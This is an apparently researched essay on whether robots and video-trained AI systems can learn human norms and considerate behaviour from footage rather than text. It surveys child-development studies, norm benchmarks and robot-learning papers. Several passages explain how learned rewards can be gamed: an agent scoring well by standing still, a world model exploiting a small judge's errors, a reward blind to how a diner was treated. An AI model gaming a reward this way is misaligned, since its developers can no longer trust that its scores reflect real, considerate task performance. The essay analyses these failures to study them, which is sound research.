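Observing a person's internal reasoning could settle some of these questions. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her. Bob bets as if he has it, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and believe he has it because he seems confident. These motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could follow her reasoning would know which motive she had, but a film would show only the call.

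Writing is behaviour too, so the theorem also covers it. A note reading "sorry, I was exhausted and forgot" could in principle come from someone who wanted the patients to fall ill. But people constantly write down how they separate preferences from mistakes, in excuses, apologies, novels and complaints about colleagues. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of one another's irrationality often agree. Observation alone can't produce that agreement, so people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want, which the two call normative assumptions. A language model has to predict those judgements to predict text, so it has a reason to learn the assumptions behind them, whereas silent footage of nurses shows the same lapses without the judgements.

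### Twenty people at a red light

Norms raise a similar problem. Twenty people, one after another, wait at a red light with no cars in sight. One hypothesis is that there is a rule against crossing. Another is that people dislike crossing on red, as they might dislike walking through a puddle, and nobody thinks that anyone else ought to wait. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence $D$ on the odds:

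$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid D)}{P(\text{dislike} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{dislike})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{rule})}{P(D \mid \text{dislike})}.$$

If each hypothesis gives a 95% chance that a person will wait, the last factor is $(0.95/0.95)^{20} = 1$, and observing any number of additional people would not change the odds.

Then one person crosses, and a woman at the kerb scolds him. If the probability of scolding is 0.3 when there is a rule and 0.02 when there is only a dislike, her scolding shifts the odds by a factor of 15 towards the rule. An observer who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 94% sure that a rule exists.

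The factor is exactly 1 only if the rule and the dislike would make people wait equally often. If people would wait 95% of the time because of the rule and 94% because of the dislike, seeing twenty people wait would shift the odds toward the rule by a factor of 1.24, and seeing a thousand wait would shift them by about 40,000. But an observer doesn't know in advance how strongly people dislike crossing and can assume whatever strength fits the data, so the frequency of waiting is never evidence against the dislike for long. Even a thousand observations would mostly test the guess that the dislike makes people wait 94% of the time rather than 95%.

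A crossing on red that nobody comments on is weak evidence against a rule. It multiplies the odds that the rule exists by $0.70/0.98$, or about 0.71, so it takes eight such crossings to cancel the evidence from one scolding. If the rule exists, each crossing on red provides 0.83 bits of evidence for it on average, while each person who waits provides none. An observer would need about five crossings to expect a 15 to 1 shift in favour of the rule. If one pedestrian in 200 crosses on red, the observer would have to film nearly a thousand people.

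Apologies and repairs also suggest that a norm exists. If a man crosses, notices a small child watching and says sorry to her mother, a mere dislike of crossing hardly explains the apology. Nor does a mere dislike of litter explain why someone who drops a wrapper goes back for it after catching a stranger's eye. It also matters who objects, since a driver may shout simply because he had to brake. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on child development, argues that a person may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, while enforcing it as an unaffected bystander indicates that the person cares about the group's ways for their own sake.

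Moments when people show disapproval are probably rare in ordinary footage, though this is a guess because researchers in this area have not counted them. A predictive model may also miss them, since a raised eyebrow takes up a few pixels for half a second and silent video of a scolding shows the speaker's mouth moving but leaves out the words.

### What a camera records well and badly

| Aspect of conduct | How well footage shows it | Example |
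|---|---|---|
| Personal distance | Well | How far apart strangers stand at a bus stop |
| Turn-taking | Well | Who goes first when two people reach a door |
| Care in handling | Well | How people pick up a baby, compared with a bag of flour |
| Reasons | Badly | A man standing outside a shop may be queuing or waiting for his wife |
| Exceptions | Badly, because they are rare | A waiter taking away a full plate because glass fell into it |
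| Forbidden acts that never occur | Not at all | A host searching a guest's handbag |
| Private conduct | Hardly at all | What people do with a lost wallet when they are alone |

Video is a good source for learning norms that people follow all day without thinking. Strangers on video keep some distance from each other, so a model that predicts their movements has to learn that distance. People rarely write such norms down, so an agent trained on little text might even learn more about them than a language model does.

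Acts that never occur are the hardest to interpret. Suppose that in a million hours of video nobody searches a guest's handbag or pours soup into a piano. Both acts have a frequency of zero, but the first is tempting and forbidden, while the second is merely pointless. A household robot needs to tell them apart because it may one day have a reason to search a handbag. Human writing offers evidence of the difference, since people often write about snooping and rarely about pouring soup into pianos.

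Video training data also misrepresents how often things happen, because people are more likely to upload a quarrel than a dull walk to the shops. Suppose that a crossing which ends in a scolding is 20 times as likely to reach a video site as one that doesn't. Where a rule exists, scoldings then make up $6/(6 + 0.7)$, or 90%, of the uploaded crossings, and where there is only a dislike they make up $0.4/(0.4 + 0.98)$, or 29%. A clip of a scolding shifts the odds in favour of a rule by about 3 to 1 instead of 15 to 1. A clip of a crossing without a scolding shifts them almost 7 to 1 against the rule, though the same crossing seen on the street would be weak evidence. A learner can only correct for this if it knows the factor of 20, which it can't work out from the clips.

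Staged scenes also misrepresent ordinary behaviour. V-JEPA 2 was trained partly on tutorials, which show someone doing a job properly with nobody else in the room. Television drama is full of confrontation and apology, so it might teach a model a good deal about sanctions, but its characters say aloud many things that people would normally keep to themselves. Some people also change their behaviour when they are being filmed, for example by waiting at a red light they would otherwise cross.

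### What children infer from watching

Children learn norms from much less data than these calculations suggest. In a 2016 experiment by the psychologist Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds watched an adult do something with an object, without any word or sign that this was the proper way to do it. When someone else did it differently, the children objected. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a study of children in the Congo Basin, summarises wider research in which three-year-olds who had seen an adult use an object "correctly" only once protested when someone used it differently, and five-year-olds made up their own norms in new games.

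As the red-light calculation shows, a single action is no evidence for a rule. The children must be supplying the rule themselves, and Schmidt and colleagues concluded that they have a natural tendency to go from "is" to "ought". This looks like one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people must share. It helps children learn quickly, because most of what adults do in front of them is acceptable, but it must also lead them to mistake habits for rules. There is no obvious reason why a video model would share this tendency. If engineers built it in, a robot might treat one family's way of stacking plates as a duty.

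Three-year-olds have also been listening to people talk for three years. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed 11-month-olds scenes in which an individual behaved either like the others in a group or differently, and the others then approved or disapproved. The infants' pupil responses indicated surprise when the group rejected someone who had conformed or welcomed someone who hadn't. Children of that age don't yet react to norm violations themselves, but they seem to expect sanctions to follow nonconformity before they can speak. This suggests that a learner can pick up the connection mainly by watching, though evolution may have prepared infants to notice it.

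Children don't always give sanctions as much weight as the red-light example suggests. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* distinguishes descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people think one should do). As the title indicates, the children followed what the group did more than the reaction to it.

Infants may also prefer people who help others, but the evidence has become much weaker. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the infants later reached for the helper. In a 2011 experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another puppet trying to open a box over one that had hindered it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of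 Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to repeat that result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study with animated video and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, as would be expected by chance. The largest attempt, by Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, involved 37 laboratories and analysed data from 567 infants, some of whom saw a control version in which the characters pushed an inanimate object. Of those who saw the helping and hindering, 49% preferred the helper.

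Sceptics also offer another explanation for the original result. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* suggests that infants respond to conspicuous events in the scene, such as the climber bouncing happily at the top, and not to the helping. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the bouncing against social cues and reported that the preference depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find the preference when it measured where infants look instead of what they reach for, but it also lists five failed replications. The preference is now weak evidence for any claim that watching people is enough to make a learner favour the kind ones.

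### Do values live in language?

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, would expect an agent trained on little text to miss most of what matters in human values. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that these values are "primarily linguistic concepts". On his account, people learn about the world much as a language model does, by predicting what they see and hear. Because people talk so much about right and wrong, judge each other in those terms and lecture their children, concepts such as fairness become prominent in each person's picture of the world. Approval from others then gives these concepts an emotional charge, which spreads to nearby concepts. He thinks this is why political opinions that have no logical connection tend to go together.

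Inborn rewards matter less in Millidge's account than in Byrnes's. Hunger and cold dominate when pressing, but once people have met these needs they ask what they should do, and their culture has already provided an answer. Millidge concludes that an AI trained on data like a person's, which he describes as mainly text about values, should form similar concepts, and that training must then attach the AI's motives to those concepts. He calls the theory speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects".

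Some evidence from late language learners supports him. The psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults and adolescents in Nicaragua, where a new sign language has been developing since the late 1970s. Adults who had learned an early form of it as children used few signs for thinking or believing, and they did badly on a test of predicting what a person with a false belief would do, although the test used very little language. Over the two years of the study, those whose vocabulary for mental states grew also improved on the test. Decades of living among other people and watching them had not been enough to teach these adults this skill. Their situation is the nearest human parallel to that of an agent trained on video without text. The study was small, though, and it tested their understanding of beliefs, not their values.

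People can also say directly whether a behaviour is a norm or a preference, which watching twenty people at a red light can't show. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose some items and then heard an adult or another child recommend different ones, either as what people conventionally use or as what the speaker liked. The children gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the recommendation as a norm. What they saw was much the same in both cases, and only the wording distinguished the norm from the preference.

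Millidge has explained that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts, which mostly correspond to words. His claim is more convincing on this reading than if "linguistic" meant literally made of words, because people can easily value a thing under one meaning of a word and not another, and some find it hard to say what they value. But this reading does not imply that an agent needs text, because a model might form some of these concepts from video. The 11-month-olds who expected a group to reject a nonconformist presumably did not get this expectation from being told about conformity.

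Observed behaviour reveals some norms better than others. Strangers on a bus keep their distance without ever having discussed it, and a good model of human movement could learn how much distance they keep. But people settle other questions by talking, such as whether it's fair to divide an inheritance equally when one child did all the caring. The norms people want a polite robot to follow are mostly of the first kind, while those they want a powerful robot to follow are mostly the kind they settle by talking.

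### Testing models on filmed norms

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether AI systems understand norms in physical settings. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of video filmed with head-mounted cameras. Each clip stops when the person wearing the camera has to decide what to do. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wearer could help at once, keep a safe distance or reach dry ground first. The model picks the most appropriate of five actions, then the best justification for it, and marks which of the five would be sensible. The questions cover safety, privacy, personal distance, politeness, cooperation, coordination and clear communication, and often involve a conflict between two of these.

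The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model chose both the right action and the right justification. A model that always gave the same answer would score 25.3%.

| Model | Question only | With a written description of the clip | With the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
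| People | – | – | 92.4% |

Models given only the questions did worse than always giving the same answer would have, partly because Rezaei and colleagues had removed questions that a model could answer without the clip. Every model tested with the clip did better with it than without it. Yet o3-mini, which read a description written by another model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o did with the pictures. They also classified the errors on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception.

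These scores date from mid-2025. In *NoRA* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues had people review EgoNormia's answer key, and the reviewers often disagreed with it, mainly because the preferred action neglected safety or coordination. For a scene of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer concerned clearing up afterwards. People's score of 92.4% may therefore partly reflect how the EgoNormia team chose its questions, since it kept those on which its human validators agreed.

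NoRA uses open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. A model is shown about five seconds of video and must propose reasonable next actions, supporting each with visible facts and reasons. Its answers are scored from 0 to 1 against human annotations. GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models at 0.385, while GPT-5.4, given the full instructions for annotators, reached 0.553. Li and colleagues warn against reading these scores as percentages of competence. In their pilot, three people who each named one action for each of 30 clips averaged only 0.257 against the reference actions, because reasonable people do different things and a list of approved actions can't include them all.

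A pilot in *EgoGapBench* (2026) bears more directly on the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. It added an extra option to 543 EgoNormia questions, an action that someone performs in the clip. Models chose it much more often than they chose a random extra action, and their accuracy fell. They may have confused what was happening with what should happen next, or simply preferred an answer that matched the pictures, but a robot would choose the same wrong action in either case.

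Tests with still images suggest something similar. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged cases involving five norms with 98.75% accuracy from text and 92.5% from images, and the five models in the study had the most trouble with norms about enforcing other norms. *NormViz* (2026) compared 21 models on pictures from different countries. Seventeen scored below their own overall average on Kenya, and 17 did so on India. The researchers link this to weak coverage of the Global South, but 15 models also scored below their average on the United States, and very few did on Egypt or Brazil, so the amount of English-language material can't be the whole explanation.

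A few of the models in these tests, such as o3-mini, read only text. The rest are language models that can also process images, and their scores show how well what they learned from text carries over to pictures. An agent trained without text couldn't take the tests, because the answers are sentences. Köster and Hepach's scenes would suit it better. Researchers could show a video model one scene in which a group rejects a conformist and another in which a group rejects a nonconformist, and check which scene produces the larger prediction error.

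## What robots gain from human demonstrations and human video

A robot could learn to wait for a slow eater by copying people who wait, without anybody working out why they do. Copying therefore avoids the problem that many motives and rules fit the same behaviour. It is also the most practical replacement for what language models get from text, since robotics companies already do it to save money. Fifty people spent a year building DROID, a well-known robot dataset with 350 hours of recordings. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) gathered 10,124 hours from 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads while they sewed clothes, assembled watches or did other work.

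Human behaviour can supply a behavioural prior, so the robot starts out moving roughly as people do. It can also supply a reward prior, which is a measure of success or progress learned from human examples. A robot trained with a reward prior still has to work out how to make progress, so it may end up doing things no person did.

### From a person's hand to a robot's

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot by remote control while software records the commands, so the data needs no conversion. A policy then learns to issue similar commands in similar scenes. But every hour of data requires both a robot and an operator. The handheld grippers in SWAM's training data remove the need for a robot, though people still have to use an unfamiliar tool. Video of bare hands is the cheapest to record but the hardest to convert into robot commands.

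Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, explain the conversion for a camera worn on the head. Software estimates where the camera is in the room and where 21 points on the hand are relative to the camera. The movement of the wrist is then

$$W_t = T_t H_t, \qquad \Delta W_t = W_0^{-1} W_t,$$

where $T_t$ is the position and orientation of the camera in the room at time $t$, $H_t$ is that of the wrist relative to the camera, and $W_t$ is that of the wrist in the room. Without $T_t$, a turn of the head would look like a movement of the hand. $\Delta W_t$ is the movement since the start of a short stretch of video, so the same reach gives the same numbers at any table, and a robot's wrist can follow them. For the fingers, an optimisation procedure finds angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand that match the person's hand as closely as possible without bending any joint too far.

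After this step, a clip of a person sorting cards has the same form as a recording of a robot sorting cards. The policy learns to predict the next movements from the picture, much as Video PreTraining learned from inferred key presses. The movements taken from video are approximate because the software often tracks a partly hidden hand inaccurately.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a simpler conversion for robots with two-fingered grippers. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, treat the person's palm, middle finger and ring finger as the gripper and record its movement. They don't estimate how far the hand is open, because that is hard to see while it is holding something, so the robot learns when to close its gripper only from robot recordings. Neither method captures how hard the person squeezes, since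 a camera doesn't record force.

### What the human video adds

Kareer and colleagues designed a good test of whether robots can learn anything from people. They started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on a large and varied collection of robot recordings. They then trained it on equal parts robot data and human video, using only 14 hours of human video across four tasks. In each task, the robot data covered a related job, and only the human video showed the situation in the test.

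| Task | What only the human video showed | Score without human video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | That particular home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser | That particular home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes this as roughly a twofold improvement. Only the two tidying tasks improved that much, and the average of the four rows rose from 42% to 66%, or about 1.6 times. The egg task is more informative than its modest gain suggests. Without the human video, the robot put eggs into the two cartons more or less at random, which would be right about half the time. With it, the robot mostly followed a rule that it could have learned only from people.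 Kareer and colleagues ran this task without the component that writes out sub-tasks in words, so the robot must have learned the rule through its training on movements.

The human video helped only when the model had first trained on enough varied robot data. Models with none of that pretraining, or a quarter of it, gained nothing from the human clips. Kareer and colleagues found that models with less pretraining represented human and robot scenes separately in their internal features, while in models with more pretraining the two overlapped. For two of the four tasks, human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself, but for clearing the table, robot data was much better.

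Other teams begin with human video and add robot data later. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, repair businesses and other workplaces, and then on robot demonstrations of five tasks that need nimble fingers, such as separating one card from a deck. They used 100 demonstrations for each task except rolling up a shirt, which had 20. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. *ZimaBlue* (2026) added up to 120,000 hours of human video to a model's 6,000 hours of recordings from various robots, and *Motus2* (2026) compared a video generator with and without pretraining on first-person footage.

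| Study | Human video compared | Test | With less or none | With more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 and 20,000 hours | Five finger-intensive tasks, average share completed | 30% | 71% |
| Yuan and colleagues | About 18 and 1,850 hours | Tasks in a simulated kitchen | 38% and 40% for two models | 44% and 45% |
| *ZimaBlue* | None and 120,000 hours | Real-robot tasks without task-specific training | 46% | 78% |
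| *Motus2* | None and first-person pretraining | Five finger-intensive tasks | 0% | 51% |

The gains vary widely, partly because the tests differ. Yuan and colleagues ran 240 trials, so their gains amount to 13 or 14 extra successes, and chance could produce a gap nearly that large. The result is somewhat more credible because both of their models improved. The zero for *Motus2* means that a model trained on only a little robot data could not do the tasks, so any useful pretraining would look impressive. In *ZimaBlue*, much of the benefit came in tests with unfamiliar backgrounds, distracting objects and changing light, where success rose from 22.5% to 57.5%. Human video seems especially good at preparing robots to work in new rooms.

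Zheng and colleagues also measured how well their model predicted human hand movements in videos it hadn't trained on. The error followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D,$$

where $D$ is the amount of human video. They give $D$ in hours, but the error would then fall below zero after about 3,000 hours, so the unit is presumably thousands of hours. On that reading, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, and going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours lowers it by more than a third. The models that predicted people best also did best on the robot. For these systems, then, getting better at predicting what a person's hands will do is a way of getting better at acting, as it is for a language model that predicts words.

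Developers have strong reasons to train robots on more human video. *HumanScale* (2026) compared human video with robot data at equal hours, up to 5,000, and found that models trained on human video performed better, most clearly in unfamiliar situations. The paper calls the result preliminary and tested only world action models. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model it says learned from over a million hours of first-person video, with performance still improving as the hours increased. These are the company's claims about its own product. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) mentions that DYNA-2 was post-trained before its robot tasks, so the video probably doesn't account for all of its performance.

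Most of the behaviour in such a robot may therefore come from people. Zheng and colleagues added a middle training stage with about 50 hours of human demonstrations and 4 hours of robot data, all on tabletop tasks filmed from matching viewpoints. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. Text still plays a substantial part in training all of these robots, though, because their models start from vision-language models or captioned video.

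### Learning what counts as progress

A robot can also use human video as a yardstick. Two older methods are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how this works and where it goes wrong. VIP, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned from first-person videos of everyday life without action records or text. It trained a network $\phi$ to turn each frame into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two frames reflects how far a person still has to go to get from one to the other. For a goal picture $g$, the reward at each step is the reduction in distance:

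$$r_t = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

Suppose the goal is a picture of an empty table. Carrying a plate to the kitchen earns a positive reward, and bringing it back earns a negative one. Adding up the rewards from the first frame to the last cancels everything in between:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} r_t = \lVert \phi(o_1) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_T) - \phi(g) \rVert.$$

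Apart from any discount for delay, the total reward depends only on how the scene looked at the start and at the end. A robot that took a diner's plate before she had finished, waited while she argued and then cleared the rest would get the same reward as one that let her finish, as long as the table looked the same afterwards. Sweeping everything onto the floor would also get a high reward if the camera showed only the tabletop. V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans towards goal images, has a similar weakness.

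VIP also treats the outcome of whatever a person did in a video as the goal. It learns what progress towards a smashed plate looks like from a video of someone smashing one, in the same way that it learns about clean plates from a video of someone washing up.

VIPER, which Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues published in 2023, instead gives the agent a reward at every step. A model first learns to predict videos of experts doing a task. In the experiments, these experts were trained programs and simulated robots. The agent's reward is then $\log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, the log probability the model assigns to the agent's next frame, so the reward is higher when the agent's video looks like an expert's.

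If those experts were good waiters, the reward would reflect some consideration for diners. Diners seldom shout in film of good waiters, so the model would give a frame with a shouting diner a low probability, and the robot would have a reason to avoid it. But the robot could also score well by standing still, because an unmoving scene is easy to predict. This is partly why VIPER included a bonus for exploring. The robot also couldn't learn from low probabilities how to respond if a diner collapsed, because the model would give calling for help as low a probability as carrying on with the plates.

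Newer methods often use a trained model to score video clips. *ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces one to improve a video world model for robots. Training such world models to match real footage frame by frame can produce a video that looks right but shows the gripper missing the cup. The paper's dataset contains 10,000 pairs of a video and an instruction, including real robot recordings, deliberately spoiled versions of them, and videos generated by other models. Each pair is scored out of 10, with up to three points for following the instruction, two for success, two for obeying physics, and one each for realistic contact, consistency over time, and a match between the action and its result.

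A vision-language model with 8 billion weights learned to give these marks. Because it was too slow to score every attempt during reinforcement learning, the team trained a small model with 98 million weights to imitate it. The reward for a predicted video $\hat{x}$ is

$$R(\hat{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, g_k(l, \hat{x}),$$

where $l$ is the instruction, $g_k$ is the small judge's mark on point $k$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the weight of that point. The world model then practises producing videos with higher marks, with a KL penalty for drifting from its original version.

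The world model soon produces videos unlike those the small judge learned from, and could learn to exploit the small judge's mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore had the large judge score new videos at regular intervals and retrained the small one on them. The final model scored 8.52 out of 10, 10.1% higher than the best competitor's 7.74. These scores came from the same large judge used in training, so they may favor the model. However, a different vision-language model and a small blinded study with people ranked the main systems in the same order, which makes the result more believable.

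None of the six points concerns whether the robot should follow the instruction, so a video of a robot pouring bleach into a fish tank as instructed could earn full marks if the pouring looked realistic. The reward also applies to predictions, not to the robot's own conduct. It could make those predictions too optimistic, because two of the ten marks go to success, while a planner needs a model that shows failure when an action would fail. The mark for a match between action and result should limit this. The judge started out as a vision-language model, so the reward also depends partly on what the judge learned from text.

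### Manner and regard for others

Human movement might give a robot at least two kinds of values. One is manner, or how it does a task, such as whether it handles things gently, leaves them tidy and moves in ways that people find familiar. Another is regard for others, a readiness to change what it is doing for someone's sake, for example by stopping when a person is hurt or by refusing a harmful task. A robot could have good manner without regard for others, and so serve a poisoned drink gracefully.

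Some evidence suggests that robots also pick up how people do things. On a smaller robot with three-fingered hands, Zheng and colleagues noticed that policies pretrained on human video moved more smoothly, though they did not measure it. They also gave tidiness a little weight in their scoring, taking off 0.1 for a messy fold and adding 0.2 for putting the tongs back on the table. In the work by Kareer and colleagues, the robot followed two small household customs, putting necklaces in the jewellery box and hair ties in the organiser, more often after watching people do so.

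Robots learn gentleness less easily than tidiness from human video. When Yuan and colleagues trained on more human video, the error in predicting where the robot's wrist should go fell by about 10% to 20%, but the errors for wrist rotation and fingertips didn't consistently improve. They suspect the cause is differences between human and robot hands, together with hand-tracking mistakes. Zheng and colleagues did get better results when they included finger movements in training, since policies that learned only wrist movements often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Their measure was task completion, though, which doesn't show how gently the robot handled things. Video helps least with fingertip force and timing, which determine how softly someone takes a cup from an old man's hand.

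None of these results measures concern for others. The scores count sorted eggs, removed bottle caps, folded sleeves and successful trials, and the harder tests change the lighting or the objects. In one *EgoScale* task, the robot draws liquid into a syringe and injects it into a second tube. It earns points for aiming, pulling and pushing the plunger, and throwing the syringe away, and it would earn the same points whatever the liquid was. Engineers do test whether robots stop when they bump into people, but a force limit causes that stop, so it is little evidence of what a policy learned from watching people.

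The distinction is less sharp in practice, because considerate people's habits reflect their concern for others. Someone who passes a knife handle first does it to avoid cutting anyone, and a robot that copied the movement would protect people without caring about them. This is a fair argument for human demonstrations, and copying may be enough in ordinary situations. It stops working when the habit no longer serves its purpose, for example when the robot is facing a toddler who will grab whatever it holds out.

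Researchers could adapt the egg experiment to measure this. The robot data would show tables being cleared with nobody sitting at them, and a few hours of human video would show people leaving the plates of those who were still eating. If the robot waited for new diners to finish in a new room, it would have learned some consideration from the video. Researchers could next put a guest's hand under the tray as the robot was about to set it down, a situation missing from both sets of recordings. A robot that waited for the diner but lowered the tray onto the hand would have learned only a custom about plates. The original egg task used five hours of human video, so collecting the data is not the main obstacle.

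### What the recordings leave out

Developers choose footage to teach skill, and this can remove consideration for others that the original recordings showed. Yuan and colleagues cut their recordings into complete actions, each with a recognisable goal and a visible end. Together with checks on video quality and hand tracking, this reduced about 18,000 hours to roughly 1,850. Models trained on the resulting clips predicted robot movements better than models trained on uncut recordings.

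As an invented example, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 recordings of people clearing tables include someone who is still eating. The worker leaves the plate in 40 of them and takes it in 10. A filter then keeps only recordings that end with an empty table. All 10 recordings where the worker takes the plate pass, but only 5 of the other 40 do, because in the remaining 35 the diner is still eating when the recording stops. The worker now takes the plate in 10 cases out of 15, or 67%, compared with 20% before filtering. A robot that copied the filtered set faithfully would take plates from people who are still eating more often than the recorded workers did. Any filter for visible completion pushes in this direction. If each clip shows a single action, the waiting is lost entirely, because a decision not to act leaves no action to show.

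Such filters help, so developers are unlikely to drop them. Amirian and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which unfiltered first-person video made a robot policy slightly worse than one trained on robot data alone. When the team kept only steady clips with a visible hand, about a quarter of the hours, the video made the policy slightly better. In another study they mention, 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator produced a more successful policy than 300 from six operators of mixed ability. Developers therefore have good reason to look for the most skilful demonstrators, who aren't necessarily the most considerate.

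The data often leaves out people other than the camera wearer too. Before releasing HubEgo-100K, Amirian and colleagues removed footage in which their software detected a child or another person's face, along with five seconds on either side. They also removed the sound and every task that involved caring for another person. These removals were reasonable, since a passer-by hasn't agreed to appear in a robot's training data. They then kept only the stretches in which the contributor's hands were doing the named task, and they estimate that 96.9% of the remaining time is on task. Several of these rules would have removed footage of a seamstress putting down her work to help a colleague with a cut finger.

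Other collections do include social life. Ego4D recorded people's everyday activities, with sound for part of the footage. But Ego4D makes up only about 1,340 of the 47,000 hours that Zhou and colleagues assembled for SWAM, and it affects the robot's movements only indirectly, through video prediction. A language model's training text, by contrast, is mostly about people and what they do to each other.

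Refusals are missing for the simpler reason that people who record a named task have already agreed to do it. Anyone who thought the task was wrong would not have taken part or would have stopped recording. The footage therefore shows thousands of people doing the labeled task and nobody refusing, so a robot trained on it would have little refusal behavior for later rewards to strengthen.

Some situations have no human demonstrator. A robot may be strong enough to break a wrist without noticing, or it may keep working through a fire alarm because smoke doesn't bother it. The people in the videos never had to restrain themselves deliberately in these ways, because pain and fear already restrained them. Zheng and colleagues found that more human video gave steadily better results over the range they tested, but more hours of people doing their jobs would not show these cases.

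Developers could stage such scenes. Actors could play the diner who hasn't finished, the child with a hand in the drawer and the colleague with a cut finger, and operators could show the robot stopping, stepping back or fetching help. The results of Kareer and colleagues suggest that a few hours can teach a new rule to a model that already has enough robot experience. Staged scenes would cover only the accidents that somebody had thought of, and guardrails in a written objective have the same weakness. Researchers could use the robot from the egg experiment, or a similar one, to test whether training on twenty staged accidents would prepare it for a different kind of accident.

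## What captions and language instructions bring into a video-trained system

Staging accidents on film is slow, but anyone can write "don't put the tray down on somebody's hand" in a few seconds. The instruction also applies to trays and rooms nobody filmed, as long as the robot can connect the words with what its cameras show. Developers already add language to video-trained systems by training video models on captions, steering video generators with text encoders, giving robots written instructions, and having language models write rules or check plans. Each method gives the system a different part of what a language model gets from human writing, and most convey concepts more easily than dispositions.

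### Captions as training labels

Caption co-training means training a video model together with text that describes the videos. One common form teaches a model to match each clip with its own caption. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, made this contrastive training popular. One network turns clip $i$ into a list of numbers $z_i$, and another turns its caption into a list $w_i$. For a batch of clips and captions, training minimises

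$$-\log \frac{e^{\langle z_i, w_i \rangle / \tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle z_i, w_j \rangle / \tau}},$$

where $j$ runs over all the captions in the batch and $\tau$ controls how heavily near misses count. The loss is low when a clip lies closer to its own caption than to the others, so the video network learns whatever distinctions it needs to tell the captions apart. If one caption mentions a man helping a woman through a door and another mentions a man pushing her through it, the network has to separate helping from pushing. If both captions read "two people at a door", it has no reason to.

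Captions can bring concepts into a video model, but only the concepts that caption writers named. The model doesn't choose any actions, so it acquires no dispositions.

There is little clean evidence on whether training with language improves a robot's vision. Garcia and Isik's low scores for V-JEPA on social scenes suggest that it does. Zhou and colleagues added picture features from four existing encoders to SWAM. CLIP, SigLIP2 and Qwen3-VL had learned from images together with text, while DINOv2 had learned from images alone. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, the robot succeeded 49.5% of the time in altered surroundings without any extra features. Adding CLIP, SigLIP2 or Qwen3-VL lowered this to 42–43%, and adding DINOv2 lowered it to 39.8%. The drop was about three points smaller with the language-trained encoders, but each figure comes from 1,250 attempts, so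 chance could easily account for two of those points. The encoders also differ in many ways besides their use of language.

### One clip, three captions

A ten-second clip from a restaurant might show a waiter reaching for a woman's plate while she is eating. She covers it with her hand, and he steps back and says something. What a model can learn from the clip depends partly on what the caption writer mentions.

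The caption "A waiter reaches for a plate and steps back" names the objects and movements. A model trained on enough captions like this will recognise waiters, plates and reaching, but the words don't help it work out why the waiter stepped back.

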